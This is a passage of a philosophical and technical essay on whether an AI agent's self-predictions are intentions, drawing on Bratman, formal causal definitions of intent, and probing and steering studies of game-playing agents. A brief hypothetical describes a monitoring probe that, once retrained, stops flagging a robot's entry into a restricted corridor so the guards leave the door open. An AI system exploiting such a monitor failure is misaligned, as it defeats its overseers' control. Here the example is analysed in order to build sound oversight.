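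In reply to the charge of uselessness, Rabinowicz suggests that people can save effort by not thinking hard about options they are unlikely to choose. He also mentions the "Death in Damascus" puzzle, in which a man is trying to avoid Death, who is very good at predicting where he will go. The more the man expects to go to Aleppo, the more likely he thinks it is that Death will be there, and the more he wants to go to Damascus. His changing predictions explain why he can't make up his mind. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (Hájek 2016) rebuts many of the arguments against credences about one's own choices and suggests various theoretical roles for them.

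James Joyce (the philosopher) gives self-fulfilling predictions a role in decision itself. On his model, an agent's confidence that it will decide to do something rises as the action comes to look better, and the agent has decided when it is certain. He agrees that "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning, and he thinks that a deciding agent may ignore its earlier evidence about what it will do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that this makes his disagreement with Levi mostly verbal. Joyce treats forming an intention as forming a special kind of belief, whereas Frank Ramsey thought that the intention comes first and then provides evidence for an ordinary belief. Liu and Price seem right, and this limits how far Joyce's view can support the intention reading, because the credences in his model follow how good the options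 look, while a forecaster's credences follow the evidence.

Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) offers a better reason to reject even the weak version. Suppose a woman pays neuroscientists to ensure that she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One morning she sees the dreary weather and decides to stay on the sofa, but she remains confident that the neuroscientists will make her change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes out. Although she was sure throughout that she would walk, she still had to decide to.

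Her $f$ is flat and close to 1, because the neuroscientists will succeed whatever she predicts. She has no epistemic freedom, yet she makes a decision, so deciding can't simply be picking one of several accurate predictions. The example also counts against the intention reading. A few minutes before 7:30 she intends to stay on the sofa, while her predicted probability of walking is nearly 1. Her prediction isn't her intention even though she is happy with it, unlike the smoker who expects to give in at a party and regards that prediction as bad news.

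### Acting to make predictions come true

According to active inference, a theory of the brain, an agent can reduce the mismatch between its predictions and what it senses by changing the predictions, which is perception, or by changing the world, which is action. To raise an arm, for example, the brain predicts the sensation of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is true.

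The theory treats planning as inference too. Its literature uses "policy" for a sequence of actions, which is closer to what most people call a plan. The agent works out a probability for each plan, much as it might for each possible cause of a noise. In a simplified form,

$$q(\text{plan}) = \frac{e^{-G(\text{plan})}}{\sum_{\text{plans}} e^{-G}}.$$

Here $G$ is the plan's expected free energy, which is lower if the agent expects the plan to bring observations it prefers or to reduce its uncertainty. If $G$ is 1.39 lower for the left corridor than for the right, a delivery robot gives the left a probability of 0.8. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018), the agent then draws its action at random according to the probabilities it has calculated.

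If the robot predicts that it will go left with probability 0.8 and then draws its action from that prediction, it goes left 80% of the time. The same holds for any other probability, so $f(p) = p$ for every $p$, and every prediction is accurate. Accuracy therefore doesn't constrain the robot's choice, and $G$ alone determines it. Biehl and colleagues found that designers can replace expected free energy with other objectives, such as seeking knowledge or keeping as much influence as possible over what the agent will later sense, while leaving the rest of the method largely intact.

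The philosopher Colin Klein and the psychologists Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press have objected that theories of this kind relabel desires as beliefs. A hungry person who finds an empty cupboard ought to become less confident of eating soon. But in active inference, the "prediction" of eating has to persist despite such evidence, or the person would stop looking for food. A state that persists despite the evidence and leads the agent to change the world has a desire's direction of fit, even if the theory calls it a prediction.

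Defenders can correctly reply that the equations work equally well under either name, but in doing so they concede the point about belief. A delivery robot built this way would still have a goal distribution separate from its expectations. The probabilities it gives to its plans are a better candidate for something like intention than either, because the robot acts on them. But these probabilities depend on its preferences as well as its evidence. If its designers made it prefer quiet corridors, the 0.8 could change without the robot learning anything new.

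### Forecasts and controlling states

Suppose a probe trained on an ordinary delivery robot outputs 0.8 for "I will enter the left corridor". The robot's training is over, and its policy never receives the probe's output. Changing the output to 0.1 would not change the robot's behavior, and it would still go left on 80% of days. With respect to the probe, $f$ is flat, so evidence determines the one accurate value, as it does for a forecast of rain.

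Liu and Price imagine a similar case, in which a pocket digital assistant predicts its owner's actions from past purchases and restaurant bookings. Someone could count the assistant's credences as the owner's whenever the owner has none, and call the two a single agent. Liu and Price sympathise with people who would refuse to call this combination an agent. A probe is in much the same position as the assistant, except that it uses the robot's internal activity instead of records of purchases and bookings.

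The situation is different if the robot's network selects a corridor while the robot is still at the charging dock, stores the choice as a pattern of activity, and uses that pattern to steer at the junction. Changing the pattern would then change where the robot goes. Even if a probe could read the pattern almost perfectly, the candidate for an intention would be the pattern, not the probe's output.

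Engineers could also make a robot's actions depend on a forecast by feeding the output of a prediction head back into the policy. Suppose the robot's $f$ for going left has the same shape as the climber's, and the engineers keep training the head to match what the robot does while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. If the head starts at 0.55, training will push it up to about 0.95, and if it starts at 0.45, down to about 0.05. Two robots in the same building could therefore end up preferring opposite corridors, even if neither corridor is better. Both would predict their own choices accurately, though neither had any evidence for its prediction at the start.

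In this example, the prediction controls the action, but the robot makes that prediction only because of how its weights happened to start. If reward also adjusted the head, training could favour the prediction that leads to the better corridor. The robot would then hold that prediction partly because of its effects, which is much closer to an intention. The direction of the effect also matters, since the smoker's expectation that she will smoke leads her to leave her cigarettes at home, which makes her less likely to smoke.

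A probe's forecast can also affect the action it predicts if people respond to it. Suppose a robot will enter a restricted corridor with probability 0.95 unless someone stops it, and guards lock the door whenever the probe's output is above 0.5. The robot then stays out whenever the output is above 0.5 and gets in 95% of the time otherwise, so no output is accurate. Together, the robot and the guards behave like the contrary agent. If engineers retrained the probe on these records, it would learn to give low outputs in the situations where the guards had stopped the robot, and the guards would then leave the door open. The engineers should instead train it to predict what the robot would do if nobody interfered, using days on which the guards ignored its output.

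## What an intention has that a prediction lacks

Suppose the delivery robot's wheels leave black marks on the floor of the left corridor but not the right one, and the robot has learned this. It goes left with probability 0.8, so it assigns probability 0.8 to both "I will enter the left corridor" and "I will mark the floor". According to the intention reading, it intends both to the same degree. But the robot doesn't go left in order to mark the floor. The marks are a side effect, an outcome that an agent expects from its action but doesn't act to bring about.

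More accurate probabilities wouldn't help. The robot marks the floor on exactly the days when it goes left, so an accurate predictor gives going left and marking the floor the same probability after every possible history. When the robot settles on the left corridor, both probabilities jump to nearly 1. The jump is a sign that the robot has decided something, but it doesn't show whether the robot has decided to go left or to mark the floor.

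A defender of the intention reading could reply that people sometimes count expected side effects as intended. Jeremy Bentham called such consequences "obliquely" intentional. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) reports a legal example from Hal Ashton, in which someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it and so indirectly intends murder. This rule may be right for assigning blame. But the bomber's plan still works if everyone on board survives the plane's destruction and fails if the plane survives, a difference that the robot's two probabilities don't capture.

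### What intentions do in a plan

Michael Bratman explains the difference by what an intention does once someone has formed it. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he describes people as "planning creatures" who settle some matters in advance so that they can coordinate what they do later. Their plans are usually partial, and intentions have three roles in completing them. An intention poses problems about means, so a robot that intends to deliver a parcel has to work out how to reach the office. The intention also rules out conflicting options, such as lending the robot's battery to another robot. Finally, it guides the robot's efforts, so the robot checks whether it is succeeding and tries again if it isn't.

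The robot's prediction that it will mark the floor does none of this. The robot doesn't look for ways to mark the floor, and the prediction gives it no reason to refuse softer wheels that leave no marks. If its wheels leave no marks one day, the robot doesn't go back and try again.

Bratman also points out that intentions have to be consistent in a way that desires don't. He can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. The robot's predictions of 0.8 for the left corridor and 0.2 for the right are consistent as probabilities, but if they were intentions, the robot would intend to go both ways.

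Bratman's video game example shows that aiming at something doesn't always involve intending it. He plays two games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but playing both improves his chances of hitting one. If he hits the first target through skill, he hits it intentionally. Yet he can't have intended to hit it, because he would then have intended to hit the other one too, and the two intentions would conflict with what he knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* accordingly distinguishes an intention for the future from the intention with which someone acts and from acting intentionally. Evidence that a robot is aiming at something therefore doesn't show that it has a plan in Bratman's sense.

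In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) turned Bratman's three roles into a formal logic. They define an intention as a kind of persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it has achieved the goal, learned that the goal is impossible, or lost its reason for pursuing it. One aim of the logic was to let agents foresee side effects without intending all of them, and persistence helps explain how they can. If engineers fit the robot with softer wheels, the robot stops expecting to mark the floor and doesn't try to restore the marks, whereas a robot with the persistent goal of marking the floor would look for another way to do it.

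### A critique from reinforcement learning

The conference paper *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) argues that Bratman gets the order of intention and planning wrong. It reads him as saying that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and switches a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means. In reinforcement learning, an agent with a model of its environment plans by simulating sequences of actions and comparing the results. The paper cites experiments in which people make a first choice that affects, with some probability, which options they will have next. Their first choices depend on that probability and on the rewards available later, as they would if people were running such simulations.

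If planning is simulation, deliberation is part of planning, so an intention can't end deliberation before planning begins. An agent also selects ends and means together. A robot that compares "go left and deliver if the way is clear" with "go right and deliver late" never chooses its end before considering the means.

The paper is probably right that people rarely choose ends in isolation. Few people decide to visit a friend abroad without some idea of what the journey involves. But the core of Bratman's theory is that people treat a choice as settled in their later reasoning, however they reached it. If the robot's simulations give both corridors the same value, more simulation won't break the tie. The robot can still settle on the left corridor, as Bratman observes people do, and then arrange to collect a second parcel there, even though the simulated values haven't changed.

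An agent also has practical reasons to stop recalculating. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Eleanor Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that sticking to a goal saves mental effort, protects the goal from interference, and sustains motivation when there is no immediate reward. Reinforcement learning allows something similar. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* itself mentions "options", which group many small movements into a single choice. An agent that selects an option and carries it through doesn't reconsider at every step.

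This reply shows that commitment is useful, but not that trained agents have it. An agent that runs its simulations afresh at every step could predict its own path perfectly without any state that plays Bratman's three roles. Researchers could test for commitment by waiting until the robot has started down the left-hand corridor, then making the right-hand one slightly better, even allowing for the trip back. A robot that recalculates everything would turn round, whereas a committed robot would carry on unless the gain were large.

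### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, as distinct from an intention for the future. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to collect the insurance but not to destroy the car.

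To apply this to the delivery robot, we need to give it a reason to go left, since the right corridor is always open. Suppose the left corridor is shorter, and the robot takes it when its parcel is urgent, which is on 80% of days. On those days a delivery is worth 10, and the delay from going right subtracts 4. The left corridor is clear 70% of the time, so going left is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ on average. Going right is worth $10 - 4 = 6$, and staying at the charging dock is worth 0.

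Now suppose that someone will mark the floor whatever the robot does. Going right is still worth 6 and staying 0, so the robot still goes left. This shows that it doesn't intend to mark the floor. Suppose instead that the parcel will reach the office whenever the left corridor is clear, even if the robot stays at its dock. Staying is now worth 7, as much as going left, so delivering the parcel is the robot's reason for going left. The robot also intends to enter the left corridor, as a means, because if a moving walkway were going to carry it down that corridor whatever it chose, every other choice would be worth 7 too.

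The formal condition compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat\pi$ from a reference set of policies that it could have followed instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{U} U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big].$$

The left side is the expected utility of what the agent does. On the right side, the agent follows $\hat\pi$, but the outcomes in the set $Y$ still take the values they would have had under $\pi$, in the circumstances listed in $W$. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if the inequality holds but would fail without any one of the outcomes in $Y$ or circumstances in $W$. $Y$ can contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. She intends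 all three outcomes. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, since the inequality holds without it.

The expectations come from the agent's own causal model. A man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, doesn't intend the death he causes, even if the pedestrian turns out to be his uncle. The definition therefore needs the agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to, such as the robot's 0.7 for a clear corridor, and the value of each outcome to the agent. It doesn't use the robot's prediction of 0.8 that it will go left.

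### Inferring intentions from changes in behaviour

Researchers seldom know an agent's causal model or its utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Let $\Gamma$ be a function that gives the policy the agent adopts in each version of its environment, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the ordinary version. The agent behaviourally intends the outcomes in $Y$ if

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{Y_{\pi|W}}),$$

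again with $Y$ and $W$ as small as possible. In other words, researchers guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent does something else.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must choose a policy with the highest expected utility in every version of the environment, and it must switch from $\pi$ to $\hat\pi$ when the two are equally good. Guaranteeing the outcomes that $\pi$ would have produced doesn't change the value of $\pi$. If an optimal agent switches to $\hat\pi$ under this guarantee, then $\hat\pi$ must now be at least as good as $\pi$, which is what the inequality requires. Conversely, if the guarantee makes $\hat\pi$ better than $\pi$, an optimal agent has to switch. If it makes them equal, the agent switches because of the second condition.

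Real agents don't meet these conditions exactly. Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't been running there to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places do change course when the coin is moved, so getting the coin was their reason.

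An agent that has an intention might still fail to adapt, though. It might be after coins but fail to recognise one in an unfamiliar place. Similarly, a delivery robot might set off even though someone else has already delivered the parcel, because it has never encountered that situation. Adapting is therefore better evidence for an intention than failing to adapt is against one.

A change in behaviour can also be misleading evidence of intention. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that the user would know how to make C-4, because it refused once that outcome was guaranteed. But the added sentence also named the explosive. Ward and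 colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions before, or that the sentence may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. A good test has to guarantee the outcome without giving the agent any other reason to change its behaviour.

The behavioural definition also applies very widely. A thermostat leaves its own heater off if another heater is going to keep the room warm, so by this definition it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth, and consider the definition more appropriate the better a system fits the description of a rational agent.

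### The choice of alternatives and variables

Ward and colleagues developed their definition from one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. On that earlier account, an agent intends an action if it had an alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. So the robot intends to go left, because 7 is more than 6 or 0. The agent intends to affect a variable, such as whether the parcel arrives, if some alternative becomes at least as good once the variable is going to take the same value anyway. In Ward and colleagues' notation, the condition is

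$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_U U\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_U U_{Y_\pi}\Big],$$

which is the same inequality without the list of circumstances.

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends the best value it considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that an agent may have no influence over when the best value occurs. A video app might do best when a user falls asleep with it running, but if the app can't make users fall asleep, it would be odd to say it intends them to.

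Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account handles failure more naturally than Ward and colleagues' does. If an obstruction stops the robot from delivering the parcel, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can still say that it intended to. Ward and colleagues define which outcomes an agent intentionally causes, and in this case the robot doesn't cause a delivery. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that their definition fits ordinary usage less well when success is uncertain. They would say that a surgeon with a 30% chance of curing a patient hopes, rather than intends, to cure them.

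Both definitions depend on which alternatives the researcher includes. If the robot's only alternative is the right corridor, the parcel would arrive either way, so guaranteeing delivery still leaves going right worth less than going left. The robot therefore intends to save time by going left, but not to deliver the parcel. If staying at the dock is also an alternative, the robot intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar case of a man choosing between two jobs with the same pay, one of which would impress his girlfriend. He takes that job just to impress her if the other job is his only alternative, but also for the money if he could choose not to work.

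There is some basis for this, because the question "why did the robot go left?" can mean either "why left rather than right?" or "why did it go anywhere?"

The choice of variables is a more serious problem. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it before it reaches the five. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for the man dying, the person who diverts it intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate if the person can't even imagine hitting the man without killing him.

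The same goes for the delivery robot, whose wheels always mark the floor of the left corridor. If one variable stands for both entering the corridor and marking the floor, the robot intends to mark the floor too. Calling the marks a side effect assumes that one can happen without the other, and that the robot would respond differently if that happened. The robot's predictions can't establish this as long as the two always happen together.

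### Measuring how close a policy comes to an outcome

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, wanted a method for investigating accidents. They compare the probability that an agent's policy reaches some event with the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could achieve from the same state $s$:

$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}.$$

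This "intention-quotient" is 1 if the agent does everything it can to bring about the event and 0 if it does everything it can to avoid it. The denominator is the "scope of agency", which measures how much the agent's choices can affect whether the event happens. The case study counted an average quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided the average scope of agency was at least 0.5.

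In the case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. For the accident itself, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope of agency was only 0.18, because no policy could have made much difference. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore varied the ice, the truck and the pedestrian's caution. Over 21 scenarios, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope of agency reached 0.50, which they took as evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. For a second car, the quotient was about 0.53, and the question of intention was still undecided after 100 scenarios. A third car's quotient was 0.14, which counted as evidence against intention.

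Before the delivery robot learns whether its parcel is urgent, its quotient for going left is 0.8, because the lowest and highest achievable probabilities are 0 and 1. Its quotient for marking the floor is also 0.8, which under this method counts as evidence that the robot intends to mark the floor. The method could also wrongly suggest that a car built only to hurry intends to collide, if driving fast happened to bring its chance of a collision close to the maximum. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the agent believes, and for this and other reasons they claim only incomplete evidence of intention.

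The result for delivery depends on what else the robot can do. If it can stay at its dock, the quotient is 0.76, just above the threshold. If it has to take one of the corridors, the worst it can do is always go left, which delivers 70% of the time. The quotient is then $(0.76-0.7)/(1-0.7) = 0.2$, and the scope of agency is 0.3, which is too low to support any conclusion.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues' policy graphs measure the strength of an intention by the probability that the agent will fulfil a desire, and they have the same difficulty with side effects. At a commitment threshold of 0.75, the robot counts as intending to go left, to deliver and to mark the floor. Raising the threshold to 0.78 removes only the intention to deliver. They could reply that an observer has to propose each desire first and nobody would propose marking the floor, but then the observer separates the robot's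 aims from its side effects.

Their method for explaining single actions does even worse here. It checks whether an action raises the probability of fulfilling a desire. Going left lowers the probability of delivery from 0.76 to 0.7 and raises the probability of marking the floor from 0.8 to 1. If an observer had listed both desires, the method's best explanation would be that the robot went left to mark the floor. At most, the method could describe going left as a gamble on delivery. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that policy graphs can't answer counterfactual questions, which need a causal model.

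The table compares the verdicts, using a commitment threshold of 0.75 for the policy graph and including staying at the dock among the alternatives.

| Test | "Go left" | "Deliver" | "Mark the floor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention reading | 0.8 | not covered | 0.8 |
| Ward and colleagues | intended as a means | intended | not intended |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | intended | intended | not intended |
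| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | evidence of intention (0.8) | evidence of intention (0.76) | evidence of intention (0.8) |
| Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues | intended (0.8) | intended (0.76) | intended (0.8), if an observer proposes it |

Researchers can't separate going left from marking the floor by comparing the robot's policy with other policies, because every policy does one as often as the other. They have to consider a change in the world, such as softer wheels or a floor that someone else will mark anyway.

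### Intent without a model of the world

All of this seems to assume that the agent has some idea of what its actions lead to, but Ashton and Franklin argue that an agent can have intentions even if it has no model of the world and just looks up an action for each situation. They apply Duff's definition, which requires a desire, a belief and an action based on that belief. The reward supplies the desire. During training, the robot becomes more likely to go left with urgent parcels because going left with them was rewarded. Ashton and Franklin suggest that this effect of experience on its actions may be enough for the belief and for acting on it.

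One objection is that the finished robot has no belief about outcomes. It has a rule that connects urgent parcels with the left corridor, and the facts that made this a good rule may have left no other trace in its network. Ashton and Franklin concede that "perhaps we are stretching belief too far", but they also point out that people do many things intentionally out of habit, without deliberating. However, someone who drives to work out of habit can usually say where she is going. The philosopher Markus Schlosser, whose account of habits Ashton and Franklin rely on, requires an intention that is consciously accessible, and the robot's lookup rule is not consciously accessible.

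Duff also offers a test of failure, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider its action a failure without that effect. Ashton and Franklin suggest applying the test to agents that estimate future reward, by looking for something like disappointment. On an urgent day, the robot's estimate should be about 7 as it enters the left corridor. The estimate falls to 0 if the robot finds the corridor blocked and rises to 10 if it finds it clear. If the wheels leave no marks, the estimate stays the same. So this test does distinguish delivering the parcel from marking the floor.

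However, an estimate of future reward doesn't identify the outcomes behind it, so a fall from 7 to 0 could mean that the delivery has failed or that the battery is about to die. In addition, many designs use the estimate only to train the policy, in which case this kind of disappointment would play no part in the finished robot's decisions.

Ashton and Franklin end by suggesting that it may be right to call model-free agents intentional only when we consider them together with their training environment. Imagine a second robot whose trainers rewarded it for marking the floor on urgent days and for keeping it clean on other days, and suppose its network had exactly the same weights as the first robot's. The two robots would do the same thing in every situation, including those in which someone guarantees the delivery or the marks. Yet on this view, strangely, one would intend to deliver parcels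 and the other to mark the floor. A court might reasonably care about the robots' training history, since it shows what the designers were trying to achieve, but that history doesn't help predict what either robot will do next.

How a robot responds when an outcome is guaranteed is more useful for prediction, and it also resolves part of the disagreement about models. If the robot sets off down the left corridor even when someone has already delivered its parcel, there is little reason to say that it goes there to deliver anything. If it adapts sensibly to many such changes, it has learned more than a list of actions. Ward and colleagues cite a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which states that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it adapts nearly optimally to a wide range of changes. The term "model-free" describes how engineers trained an agent, so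 a model-free agent may still have learned a model.

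## Evidence that trained agents carry plans that guide them

A probe can predict an agent's route even if the agent has no stored choice guiding it along that route. To find out whether trained agents have such stored choices, researchers have looked for plans inside agents that learned to play games from reward. The first experiments only decoded what an agent was going to do. Later ones also altered the decoded state and observed what the agent did next.

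### Decoding without intervention

In one simple game, three agents have to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this game in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* The researchers then fitted linear classifiers to each agent's internal activity to predict which landmark every agent would end up covering. An agent's activity generally predicted its own landmark better than the others'. For the others, the classifiers were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and they were more accurate with the network's activity than with its raw observations.

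"Agent 2 will end up at landmark 3" is an own-action concept for agent 2, but for agent 1 it is a forecast about the world. The same kind of classifier decodes both, so successful decoding can't show which is an intention and which is a belief. These agents also had no memory from one observation to the next, so they couldn't store a decision and keep to it.

An earlier version of the agents had developed favourite landmarks. In one training run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a classifier could predict its destination without any information from its network. Matiisen and colleagues then replaced its partners with two agents that always went to fixed landmarks. The team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when the partners left landmark 3 free, but in only 2% when they left landmark 2 free. Agent 3's destination was predictable,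 but it evidently wasn't going there to get all the landmarks covered. To reduce this problem, the researchers shuffled the agents' positions during training. The 50–70% figure comes from agents trained this way.

Raiman and colleagues decoded events much further ahead from OpenAI Five, the program that played Dota 2. They used small networks as decoders to predict events, such as the team destroying a tower, from the program's memory. Tests on 1,000 self-play games and replays of matches against the world champions suggested that the memory held information about the team's objectives 30 to 90 seconds in advance. In one match against the champions, the decoder predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map, and 27 seconds later the team had reached it. By then the decoder was also predicting an attack on a tower in the enemy's base. When an enemy hero came to defend that tower, the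 decoder stopped predicting a continued attack.

A drop in the predicted odds of an attack when a defender arrives could reflect a revised intention, as when a commander calls off the attack, but a spectator who intended nothing would also lower the odds. The same method predicted when the enemy would destroy the team's own buildings, which OpenAI Five didn't intend. It also predicted that one character was about to die, and the character fled and survived. That prediction resembles the smoker's expectation that she will smoke, since the agent acted to make it false. Raiman and colleagues didn't alter the memory to see whether the team would attack something else, so their results show what the memory contained but not what steered the team.

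### A plan drawn on the board

The agent that Bush and colleagues studied is easier to intervene on because its memory has the same layout as the Sokoban board. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares. The network updates these numbers three times, in steps called ticks, before every move. The agent learned only from reward, and it solved 97.3% of new levels.

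Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They started with the two probes described earlier, which predict where the agent will step and where it will push boxes. For each square, a probe gives one of four directions or "never". The table shows F1 scores for the last layer, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The average gives all five answers equal weight so that "never", the correct answer for most squares, does not dominate the score.

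| What the probe predicts | What it reads | From the agent's memory | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent will step | one square | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Where the agent will step | 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Where boxes will go | one square | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Where boxes will go | 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The low scores in the last column are unsurprising, because a classifier that reads one square of the board uses only that square's contents, whereas the network's memory for the square can reflect the whole board. The comparison shows that the network has gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square it concerns. Reading a wider area doubled the scores from the board but improved those of the memory probes only a little.

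If the agent builds its plan by a kind of search, more time should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five moves of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plans became more accurate. They also designed levels in which the agent starts next to a box at the mouth of a corridor. It can push this box straight onto a target, but that seals off another box and target at the far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed one extra step to solve half at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path at first led straight into the nearby box. During the extra steps, the path grew backwards from the far end, and once it reached the mouth, the agent's plan changed to pushing the box out of the way.

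With more calculation, the agent's play improved along with its decoded plan, as it would if the agent were using the plan. Improvement in the plan alone would be weaker evidence of this, because a forecaster's predictions can also improve with more calculation.

The agent's plan shows which way each box will go, but it doesn't seem to include when, or which box will go first. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes read a whole layer of the memory and had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, yet they did only slightly better than classifiers that read the board. A person's plans can also leave out the order, as when someone has decided to visit both the bank and the bakery but not which to visit first.

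This matters for the intention reading, which applies to any own-action concept. A probe can assign a probability to "I will move left in four steps", but this agent probably has no intention with that content. (A linear probe would miss a timetable stored in a more complicated form.)

### Steering the agent by its plan

To test whether the plan guides the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take either a short or a long path to the boxes. Left alone, it takes the short one. Each possible answer of a single-square probe has its own list of 32 weights, $w$. The researchers added this list to the 32 numbers, $g$, that the agent stores for a square:

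$$g' = g + w.$$

The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short path, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long path. In another 200 levels, they used the same method to send a box along a longer route. As a control, they repeated both interventions with random weights of similar size.

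| Layer altered | Agent's path | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 80.6% success rate for boxes, against 4.1% for random weights, is better evidence that the content of the plan steers the agent than the 98.8% for the agent's path. For the path, random weights succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, but the standard deviation across the five sets was 37.9 points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance on the short path are enough to divert the agent. Leaving out the "never" weights also reduced success much more for the agent's path than for the box's route.

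Another intervention improved the agent's play. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels of the kind with a box at the mouth of a corridor, all of which the agent fails without extra time. They altered its memory to indicate that it would step into the corridor, but left the memory's information about the box unchanged. When they did this in the second layer, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. In Bratman's terms, the planted step posed a problem about means and ruled out a conflicting option. A forecast that merely accompanied the agent's behaviour would not have had these effects.

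### How the network settles on a route

Probes might still mix the plan with other things that vary alongside it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan of a separately trained network of the same design without using probes. The part of the memory they studied holds 96 numbers for each square, and 59 of these represent future movements. One, for example, is high on squares from which a box will move right.

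Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the plan it carries over from one move to the next. When they erased the earlier values of the 59 numbers and let the network recompute them from the current board, the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 numbers reduced that share by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

They also compared ways of making the agent choose a different next move. Directly editing the numbers for box movements worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe of the same movements. For the agent's own movements, direct editing worked 53.2% of the time and the probe only 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes give some weight to numbers that merely correlate with the plan. An accurate probe may therefore be a poor tool for steering an agent. This is consistent with Bush and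 colleagues' 98.8%, because they redirected the agent over a whole level, partly by blocking the alternative.

This network also shows how an agent can choose between equally good routes. Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first, both routes are active in the network's memory. The numbers for different directions suppress one another at each square, so the slightly stronger route soon shuts off the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. A built-in bias breaks the tie, so the network doesn't need evidence that one route is better or that the network is more likely to take it.

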